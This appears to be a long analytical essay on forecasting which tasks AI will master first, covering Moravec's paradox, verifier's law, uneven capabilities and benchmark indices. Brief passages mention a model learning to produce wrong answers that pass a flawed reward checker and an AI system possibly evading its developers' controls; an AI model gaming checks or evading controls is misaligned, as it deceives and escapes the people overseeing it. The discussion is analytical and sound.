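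For mechanics and plumbers, most of the evidence is about jobs. *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'* (Fore, 2026) reports that leaders at Ford and the clothing company Carhartt expect AI to assist skilled tradespeople, and that American industry still needs to fill 1.7 million skilled jobs a year. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that plumbers are near the bottom of several rankings of exposure to AI. None of this shows what robots can do, since employers would keep hiring plumbers for years after the first robot fixed a sink. The lack of any general-purpose robot that the public can try is better evidence.

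The list implies twelve pairwise forecasts, because each of the four early items should come before each of the three late ones. Nine look right so far, if art counts as a success because of music and pictures, and the three that involve management are unresolved. But someone could have got the same nine right in December 2024 without Moravec's argument, by assuming that AI would remain more advanced in software than in robotics. To test whether evolution improves the forecasts, we need cases where it implies a different order than that assumption does.

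Computer vision goes against this view. Evolution has tuned sight for hundreds of millions of years, and most people recognise everyday objects about equally well, so on this view machines should have learned to recognise them late. But machines improved dramatically at this around 2012, ten years before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil could answer that there were plenty of labelled pictures to train on, and that recognising an object is only a small part of seeing. That may be right, but then the amount of data explains the order at least as well as evolution does.

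### Whether people notice only the surprising tasks

The popular version of the paradox, which is simpler and stronger than Erdil's, is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers repeat this as a fact although nobody has tested it. A test would involve rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results, but choosing the sample is a problem.

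Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. Programmers solve these every day, and nobody writes about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts. Serious researchers mostly avoid these because they don't expect progress. The tasks that get attention are easy for one and hard for the other. Playing soccer is a good test of progress because it is easy for people and hard for AI, while web search makes a good product because computers can easily do something that people find hard. In Narayanan's view, the paradox therefore describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict what will be hard for AI.

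An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks whose difficulty for people is unrelated to their difficulty for AI.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 | 25 |
| **Hard for people** | 25 | 25 |

Let $S$ be the number of tasks with the same rating for people and AI, and $D$ the number with different ratings. When half the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for AI, as here, the correlation is

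$$r = \frac{S - D}{S + D} = \frac{50 - 50}{100} = 0.$$

Now suppose researchers ignore most of the boring tasks and the hopeless ones, and keep only 5 of the 25 in each of those two cells. Then $S = 10$ and $D = 50$, so

$$r = \frac{10 - 50}{60} \approx -0.67.$$

The researchers would see a strong paradox where none exists. The effect can even reverse a real relationship. If the two matching cells held 35 tasks each and the other two held 15 each, the true correlation would be 0.4, but if only a fifth of the matching tasks were kept, the correlation among the remaining tasks would be about -0.36.

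This shows only that the popular version *could* be an illusion. Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to the test that Narayanan wanted, and most found that difficulty for people correlates with difficulty for AI. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared AI models with children on six cognitive tasks. The tasks that were harder for the humans tended to be harder for the models too, and the better models resembled humans more closely, though they were very poor at mentally rotating objects. *CogToM* (2026) tested whether language models understand what people think and feel. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy was similar to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. But on one cluster of tasks, the experts always agreed and the models were right less than 30% of the time.

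*OSWorld 2.0* has a similar mixture. Agents scored badly on 76.3% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, and on 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. So tasks that were harder for people were usually harder for agents. But only 11.1% of the quick tasks were easy for the agents. In one task, a pop-up window kept moving across the screen. The agent correctly located the close button, but the window had moved by the time the agent clicked. People close such windows without thinking. Such failures support Moravec's claim that perceiving and acting are hard for machines, even though the overall order of difficulty isn't reversed.

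The choice of tasks can change the answer within a single study. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five kinds. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models produced while reasoning. Within a single kind of puzzle, people and models mostly agreed on which were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, from -0.51 to -0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and fairly easy for people. A researcher who used only arithmetic and mazes would probably have confirmed the paradox, even though Sudoku alone would have led them to reject it.

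None of these studies drew a random sample of all tasks, and none could, because there is no list of all tasks. The popular version therefore can't be a general law about AI, although it may be true of particular sets of tasks.

Erdil's version holds up better against this because he doesn't claim that difficulty is reversed. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, and that evolution's priorities hide the correlation we would otherwise see. Erdil could also reply to Narayanan that he used his rule to name tasks in advance. The selection effect arises when people collect striking examples after seeing how AI did, and Erdil published his list before most of the results came in.

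This is a good reply, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem, because Erdil still chose which tasks to list. He left out predicting stock prices, for example. Many people think the best investors are far better than typical ones, so the rule seems to imply that AI will master this task early, but Narayanan puts it among those that are hard for everyone.

A better test would apply the rule to a long list of tasks that someone else drew up. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) took a step towards this with more than 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Three AI models scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has a better method than AI does. Management, technical and scientific jobs ranked as the most open to automation, and maintenance,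 farming and construction jobs as the least.

The database includes many dull tasks, so Schaal's list avoids part of the selection effect, though it still leaves out most of the tasks that nobody can do, because nobody has a job doing them. But the scores are forecasts, so they show only what the theory implies. They may not show even that accurately, since the AI models could have been repeating common opinions about which jobs are at risk. The useful test will be to compare the 2025 scores with the tasks AI has automated by, say, 2030.

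### Narayanan's own claims about reasoning

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation itself. Moravec admired 1970s programs that reasoned with symbols, for instance about how to stack blocks. They worked in narrow domains with fixed rules but failed elsewhere, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Narayanan suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

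He is right about the old programs, but the later success of language models is harder to reconcile with his view. They learned to reason from text, without a body, and can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Perhaps they picked up enough common sense from human writing. If so, reasoning does need a foundation, but that foundation doesn't have to be sight and movement.

Narayanan goes further and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. He wrote that AI was still far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and suggested that one reason might be that answers there can't be checked quickly. His essay was online by February 2026, and results in mathematics since then count against the broad claim. Wang and colleagues take the recent proofs as a sign that the latest AI systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers.

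Narayanan could say that mathematics is a closed domain, like chess, because its rules determine whether a proof is correct. But a chess player can work out every legal move from the rules, whereas a mathematician may have to invent a new concept before a proof is possible. If mathematics still counts as closed, then closed domains include some of the hardest intellectual work people do, and AI's success in them should worry people more than he suggests.

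The narrower claim, that AI does worse when a task is open-ended, has held up better. AI agents are weak at choosing physics problems, and in June they failed most of the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, both of which fit the claim. There is less evidence about law. Alter (2026), in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who reported that demand for young legal associates had plummeted while demand for young pipe fitters had soared. This fits Erdil's order, but a law firm could need fewer juniors because AI reads documents quickly, even if the firm doesn't trust AI to decide how to argue a case.

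Narayanan's narrower claim, that AI will master closed domains before open ones, is itself a forecast of the order in which capabilities will arrive. He makes it in the same essay where he argues that we don't need to predict AI's capabilities, and it has been fairly accurate so far.

### Preparing for technologies that already exist

Narayanan worries that the paradox misleads people in both directions. They expect AI to run companies and governments soon because reasoning is supposed to be easy for machines, and they assume they have plenty of time before capable robots arrive because robotics is supposed to be hard. He calls the second belief false comfort, because vision also looked hard until deep learning transformed it, and most of the ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec wrote his book. The rapid rise in robot scores during 2026 makes this warning look sensible,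 even though every capability Erdil listed as late is still lagging.

Narayanan would have governments prepare for technologies that have already arrived but have not yet spread, instead of predicting breakthroughs. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little reason to doubt they would eventually work. Policymakers could have used that time to decide how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs. Many people noticed only once the cars were on the road, and some now want to ban them.

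This is good advice about jobs, where harm usually comes after a technology has spread. It works less well when harm could come soon after a capability first appears, as it could if an AI system learned to evade its developers' controls. Even the Waymo example depends on a forecast. A policymaker who wanted to prepare for driverless cars in 2010 had to believe that AI would learn to drive well, and had to choose driverless cars over all the other technologies that were then only prototypes.

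## The view that training data and feedback set the order

Erdil expected AI to automate a task earlier when there is plenty of training data for it, and Narayanan suggested that AI lags in open-ended fields because nobody can check the answers quickly. Some AI researchers think that training data and quick checking explain most of the order. If they are right, a forecaster should study how companies train AI, and can mostly ignore how long ago a skill evolved or how much intelligence it seems to take.

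Companies train language models in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text, which teaches it to imitate the people who wrote it. It tends to learn what is common in the text before what is rare. The second stage, *reinforcement learning*, is closer to practice. In each round, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt and assigns a reward, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

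Suppose the model makes $k$ attempts at a mathematics problem, and the reward $R_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ gets the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. One common method compares each reward with the average reward $\bar R$, and changes the model's internal settings $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $y_i$, and the term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the change that would raise this probability fastest. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each right attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. This kind of practice therefore works only on tasks the model can already do occasionally.

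Learning from feedback also depends on a reliable checker. Suppose a model gets 1% of its attempts right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones pass. About five out of six rewards go to wrong answers, so the model mostly learns to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

### Verifier's law

*Verifiability* is how quickly, cheaply and reliably a person or program can check an attempt at a task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that it varies enormously between tasks. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and almost no time to check. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

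Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for easy verification:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
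- the check can rank solutions, and not just pass or fail them

Most benchmarks meet the first four conditions but score each answer only as pass or fail. Wei notes that developers can still get a graded score by averaging the results over many examples.

He also predicts that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions will be solved within a few years. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve system has made progress on this type of problem by guessing and checking on a huge scale. An unsolved problem like this needs only one good solution, so it doesn't matter whether the system can do anything else. AI can therefore produce a remarkable result without the transferable ability that Yudkowsky associated with such results.

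Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws a similar rule from the history of computing in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether someone could write down exact rules for the work, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best question now is whether an AI can practise the work. This requires an environment that is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt).

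The requirement that the environment be resettable adds to Wei's list, which is mostly about checking results. Guests can judge a wedding quite well by the end of the evening, but the planner can't repeat it a thousand times to improve. Karpathy says that when practice is impossible, an ability has to come from imitating people or from generalising from other tasks, and he describes the second as "fingers crossed".

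### Ranking four tasks

The table gives rough scores for four tasks on these conditions. A *formal proof* is a proof written in a language that lets a program check every step.

| Task | Do people agree on what is good? | How long does a check take? | Can an AI make many attempts? | How noisy is the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Software with tests | Mostly | Seconds to hours | Yes | Somewhat, as tests miss some faults |
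| Legal argument | Partly | Months, in a real court | Only in mock cases | Very |
| Event planning | Partly | Months, for a real event | Only in simulation | Very |

Formal proof comes first, then software. Law and event planning come last and close together, with law perhaps slightly ahead because an experienced lawyer can grade a written argument in an afternoon.

This ranking broadly matches what happened. AI has proved famous theorems and writes a lot of working software, but people still plan weddings. Law is harder to judge, partly because rules about who may give legal advice can stop AI from doing work it could do.

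A match on only four tasks is weak evidence, though, and the scores above were produced after the event. Wei and Karpathy deserve more credit because they wrote in 2025, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But mathematics and code were already among AI's best subjects by then, so it was fairly safe to forecast that they would stay ahead.

Whether programming or mathematics came first depends on the milestone. Programmers were getting useful code from language models years before mathematicians got useful proofs, probably because the internet contains far more code than formal proof. Yet AI's most famous achievements so far are in mathematics. The amount of data seems to have mattered more for which ability became useful first, and how well answers could be checked seems to have mattered more for how much each could then improve.

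### Abilities that arrived out of turn

Several abilities arrived early even though their results are hard to check. Language models could hold a fluent conversation and write a passable essay well before they could prove anything difficult, and other systems were making attractive pictures at around the same time. A forecaster who relied on verifiability alone would have predicted theorem provers before chatbots. Karpathy's account can accommodate these cases, because people have produced vast numbers of conversations, essays and pictures that AI can imitate, but the explanation then depends on data as well as verifiability.

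Other abilities arrived late even though their results are very easy to check. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes models that scored around 50% on a benchmark of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A programmer could write code to draw millions of such pictures and label each with the right answer, so the task meets Wei's conditions about as well as any task could.

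Wei could fairly reply that his law is about how easy it is to *train* AI to do something, and that no company had much reason to train a model to count crossings. Where companies have put in the effort, progress has sometimes been very fast. On *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, the best AI model at first scored about 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao thought that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least." *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* recounts that OpenAI announced a score of 25% for its o3 model a little over a month after the benchmark's release. But if the law covers only what companies *could* train AI to do, forecasters also need to know what companies will choose to train it to do.

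Running a shop is a less clear case. In an Anthropic experiment that Toner describes, Claude managed a small shop in the company's office. Someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it said only that it would consider the offer. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their price. Shopkeeping looks verifiable because profit is a very objective score, but a real shop takes weeks to show whether a strategy works, and nobody can restart it with the same customers to try another. Whether this case supports the rule depends on which condition the forecaster thinks matters most.

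### OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best recent figures for separate kinds of work. It estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users (inference and serving code). These numbers appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

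Verifiability seems to suggest the opposite order, with AI learning to write serving code before it learns to diagnose problems in training runs. A program can test new serving code by running it, comparing its output with the old code's and timing both. It may take hours or days to find out whether an odd movement in a training curve is a real problem, and sometimes it never becomes clear.

There is even direct evidence that AI can learn a related kind of coding by practice. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a system called CUDA Agent to write fast code for graphics chips. It repeatedly rewrote, compiled and tested a piece of code until the code ran at least 5% faster than the output of a standard tool. According to Edge's *AI Progress Accelerates* (2026), CUDA Agent scored 100%, 100% and 92% on the three levels of KernelBench, a benchmark for this kind of code.

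OpenAI's agents succeed at serving code only a quarter of the time, perhaps partly because of the size of the tasks. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight. If monitoring jobs tend to be shorter, task size would explain part of the gap between monitoring and serving code. Serving code also has to work inside a large system that many other engineers are changing, whereas a benchmark problem is self-contained.

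Another set of OpenAI figures shows how much can go wrong between a correct diagnosis and an acceptable repair. The company set its agents to investigate changes that had made ChatGPT slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months. The agents found the cause in over 600 of them and proposed a fix in around 400. About 50 of the fixes that OpenAI shipped matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and only about 15 were exactly what an agent had written. (An unused fix isn't necessarily a bad one, since engineers may have preferred to write their own.)

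A defender of verifier's law could explain this too, by arguing that the full task is less verifiable than it looks because a test that shows ChatGPT is fast again can't show whether engineers will want to maintain the new code for years. This may well be true, but the same defender could have explained the opposite result, 79% for serving code and 25% for monitoring, even more easily.

### When companies can build the check

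The main objection to the rule is that a task's verifiability can change. Wei himself says that people can improve it by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. Formal proofs are easy to check today because people spent years building proof checkers and translating mathematics into a form the checkers accept.

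A company could do something similar for weddings. It could build a simulation with imaginary venues, caterers who reply late to emails and guests who refuse to sit near each other, then let an agent practise on it a million times. Companies chose to start with software because they expected to make more money from it and their own programmers knew how to test it.

If so, verifier's law may have cause and effect partly reversed. A company decides that an ability is worth having, pays for a way to check it, and trains a model, and afterwards people describe the task as verifiable. A forecaster should then follow the companies' spending, and the order could change whenever their priorities did. Epoch AI draws a related distinction between "deep" and "contingent" explanations of why scores on different benchmarks rise together.

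Forecasters can defend the rule against this objection by asking how much time and money it would take to make a task checkable. A programmer can write a test for a sorting program in a minute, and a team could perhaps build a tolerable wedding simulator in a year. But measuring the effects of a diet over twenty years takes twenty years, no matter how much anyone spends.

There is still a danger that people will decide which tasks are "easy to verify" after seeing which ones AI has mastered, because the label can be unclear. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have noticed. Each claim in the biography is either true or false, so in one sense it is verifiable, but an automatic check might need information that only Bray has. Two forecasters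 could therefore both accept Karpathy's rule and disagree about where biographies belong in the order.

Wei's own evidence has a gap of this kind. He argues that the law is easy to believe because most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, which leaves very few such benchmarks for comparison.

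To turn the rule into a real forecast, researchers would have to score tasks for verifiability before anyone knows how AI will do on them. They could use someone else's list of tasks, as Schaal did for the evolutionary rule. At least two people would separately score each task on each of Wei's conditions and estimate what a good check would cost to build. If they disagreed much, the rule would be too vague to use. The researchers would then publish the scores with a milestone for each task, wait a few years, and compute the rank correlation between the scores and the order of arrival. Twenty tasks would give 190 pairs, compared with six for the four tasks in the table.

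The same study should score rival predictors, such as how much training data exists and how long the task takes a person. The most useful pairs of tasks would be those for which the predictors give different orders. For example, a mechanic can check a diagnosis of a washing machine's fault by opening the machine, but there may be few recordings of faulty machines to learn from. There is plenty of advice online for families thinking of moving abroad, but nobody can check whether a particular family should have gone. A forecast based on verifiability would therefore have AI learn to diagnose washing machines before it learns to advise these families, while one based on the amount of data would have the opposite order.

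### Will the unevenness last?

Toner argues that AI's abilities may stay very uneven for a long time, so people should pay more attention to the order in which those abilities arrive. She thinks this view is consistent with AI eventually beating people at most or all things, and with great disruption on the way.

She starts with verification. It is hard to define the reward for business strategy, planning an event, or arranging a summer of camps for several children whose friends are all going to different ones. She also asks whether someone can give the AI all the information the job depends on. A program's source code is text, so a programmer can paste it in. A colleague of hers who manages research grants has to use several awkward websites, know which official guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception.

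She expects AI to take over work more slowly where somebody is trying to trick it, as in the military or on the open web, than where everyone wants it to succeed, as in a scientist's own research group. She also expects physical work to lag, including the physical parts of jobs that look purely mental. Her husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds his own equipment, and on one visit she found a takeaway container taped to it. She doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on experience could advise him well over a video call. Building trust with a group of people over years is also much harder than chatting with one person by text.

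Event planning does badly on most of these counts, since the planner has to walk round the venue and get on with the suppliers. The fact that AI is late at weddings therefore can't tell us which of Toner's reasons is responsible. Legal argument would be a better test. It is about as hard to verify as event planning, but most of what matters is already in writing and little of it is physical. If verifiability is what counts, AI should master the two at about the same time. If written information and physical presence matter more, law should come well before weddings. (Opposing lawyers do try to trip each other up, which could hold law back.)

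Some researchers think the unevenness is increasing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

This shows a gap, but a single test can't show that the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) has evidence over time. Naam compares two estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, one from benchmarks and one from companies' own work. For similar models, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Naam attributes the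 difference to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. But real work differs from benchmarks in other ways too, and Naam lists the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

Whether agents appear to be becoming more uneven can also depend on whether the gap between their success rates is measured as a difference or a ratio. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October the figures were 46% and 35%. The difference grew from 10 percentage points to 11, but the ratio fell from about 1.8 to 1.3. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do.

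METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure open-ended work directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, had models design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but AI is improving at this task too. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that AI could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Nobody can say whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is more or less progress than that. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing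 Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose standard profiles of how uneven a model's capabilities are, which would help if researchers measured successive models in the same way.

Those who expect the gaps to close make two main arguments. The first is that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, as may have happened when language models overtook specialised robot systems. The second is that models might learn to judge open-ended work, which could provide the automatic check these tasks lack. Kinniment and colleagues tested something similar by having models score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, so for now a model trained on such a judge's scores would probably learn some of the judge's mistakes.

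The other argument is that AI will take over AI research and then fix whatever AI is still bad at. Toner allows that this might be right. Its best support comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

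Even if the estimate is right, faster progress would not necessarily be more even across abilities. The doubling is in a score that combines many benchmarks, most of which consist of checkable tasks. AI research also includes open-ended work, such as choosing what to investigate. If agents speed up the checkable work most, they could further improve AI's strongest abilities before they do much for its weakest.

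They could also narrow the gap by building checks that nobody has yet funded, such as simulated weddings and mock courts. The remaining tasks would then be mostly those whose real-world results take a long time to appear. For example, an agent that could invent a thousand diets an hour would still have to wait years to learn which ones kept people healthy.

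## Whether AI abilities lie on one scale

The estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before relies on a score that combines many benchmarks into one number. Some forecasters think such a score captures most of what matters about a model. If they are right, the order in which AI will master tasks is easy to work out in principle, because every task can be placed on the same scale as the models and the easier tasks should come first. Others think no single number can sum up what a system can do, in which case there may be no general answer to which of two very different tasks is easier for AI.

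### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers can't simply average benchmark scores, because few models have taken the same tests. Old benchmarks become too easy and people stop using them, while early models never took the newer ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

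$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

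A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitted capabilities let us compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI currently sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

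Benchmark difficulties matter more than model capabilities for forecasting the order in which abilities arrive. Anyone who thinks AI has one general ability needs a measure of how much of it each task requires, and $D_b$ is an attempt at one. If AI keeps improving along this scale, it will reach 50% on the benchmarks in order of difficulty, regardless of how fast it improves.

With a higher pass mark, the order can change. Rearranging the formula shows that a model needs capability

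$$C = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

to reach a score of $s$. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 1 and slope 1, while benchmark B has difficulty 1.5 and slope 4. AI reaches 50% on A first. But it needs a capability of about 3.2 to reach 90% on A, and only about 2.05 to reach 90% on B, so it gets to 90% on B first. This happens when A mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones and all of B's tasks are about equally hard. Even if one number fully described every model, "AI will master A before B" could be true at one pass mark and false at another.

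A bigger limitation is that the difficulty estimates come from AI models' own results. If every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The scale is therefore most reliable for tasks that AI has already begun to do, but forecasters usually want to know about tasks it hasn't. The index has no difficulty estimate for planning a real wedding, for example, because none of its benchmarks involve that task.

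Ho and colleagues say one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They used a single number anyway, to see how well the simplest formula would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

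### The case against a single number

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it is a mistake to think of intelligence as a scale from less to more. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both and no correct way to list or weight them, so anyone who combines them into one score has to make choices that someone else could reasonably make differently.

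Suppose one system scores 90 on proofs and 20 on kitchen tasks, and another scores 50 on both. If the two tests count equally, the first system has the higher overall score, 55 to 50. If kitchen tasks count for 70% of the total, the first system's score falls to 41 and the second ranks higher. We can't determine which weighting is right by studying the systems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, without ever passing through a stage where its overall abilities resemble a typical person's. A bizarre mistake on an easy task therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities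 beyond that kind of test.

IQ scores may correlate with other abilities in people, but this gives us no reason to expect the same in a machine, so the warning about IQ tests is right about inferences from people to machines. It would be too strong if it ruled out all inferences from one ability to another. The weights in the example affect the ranking only because each system does better on one of the two tests. If the first system had done better on both, it would have ranked first under every weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers can measure those correlations among AI models, at least for abilities that have benchmarks.

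### How much of the variation one number captures

The usual tool is *principal component analysis*. Imagine each model as a dot in a space with one axis for every benchmark. The method finds the direction in which the dots are most spread out, which is the first component. It then finds the direction at right angles to this one with the most remaining spread, and so on. The amount of spread along each direction is a number called an eigenvalue, written $\lambda$. The share of the variance that the first component captures is

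$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_K},$$

where $K$ is the number of benchmarks. Researchers usually rescale the benchmarks first so that each has the same average and the same spread, and then the eigenvalues add up to $K$. For example, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and got a first eigenvalue of 4.50. The first component's share was therefore 4.50/5, or 90%.

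These percentages depend partly on how many benchmarks a study includes. If two benchmarks have a positive correlation of $r$, the first component captures $(1+r)/2$ of the variance, so even two uncorrelated benchmarks give a share of 50%. With twelve uncorrelated benchmarks and very many models, the share would be about 8%. A share of half is therefore strong evidence of a general factor in a study of twelve benchmarks, but no evidence of one in a study of two.

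Ilić and Gignac's study, whose result Krakauer reports, is the largest in the table below. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis. Some of these studies used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but tries to exclude variation specific to each test.

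| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Epoch AI also measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree on which models are better. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was almost as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same category.

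The sample sizes overstate how much evidence there is. Zhu counts one model at several reasoning settings as several entries. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, but many were modified copies of a few originals. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using the models' answers to individual questions, and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models get larger, gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another.

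Krakauer's fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence that AI's abilities began to separate when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. The later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says it can't be tested statistically. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the eight earlier models, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks, the first component still captured at least 61% of the variance one time in twenty. With four models, chance alone would produce shares this high more often. So 64% is compatible with both unrelated and closely related abilities.

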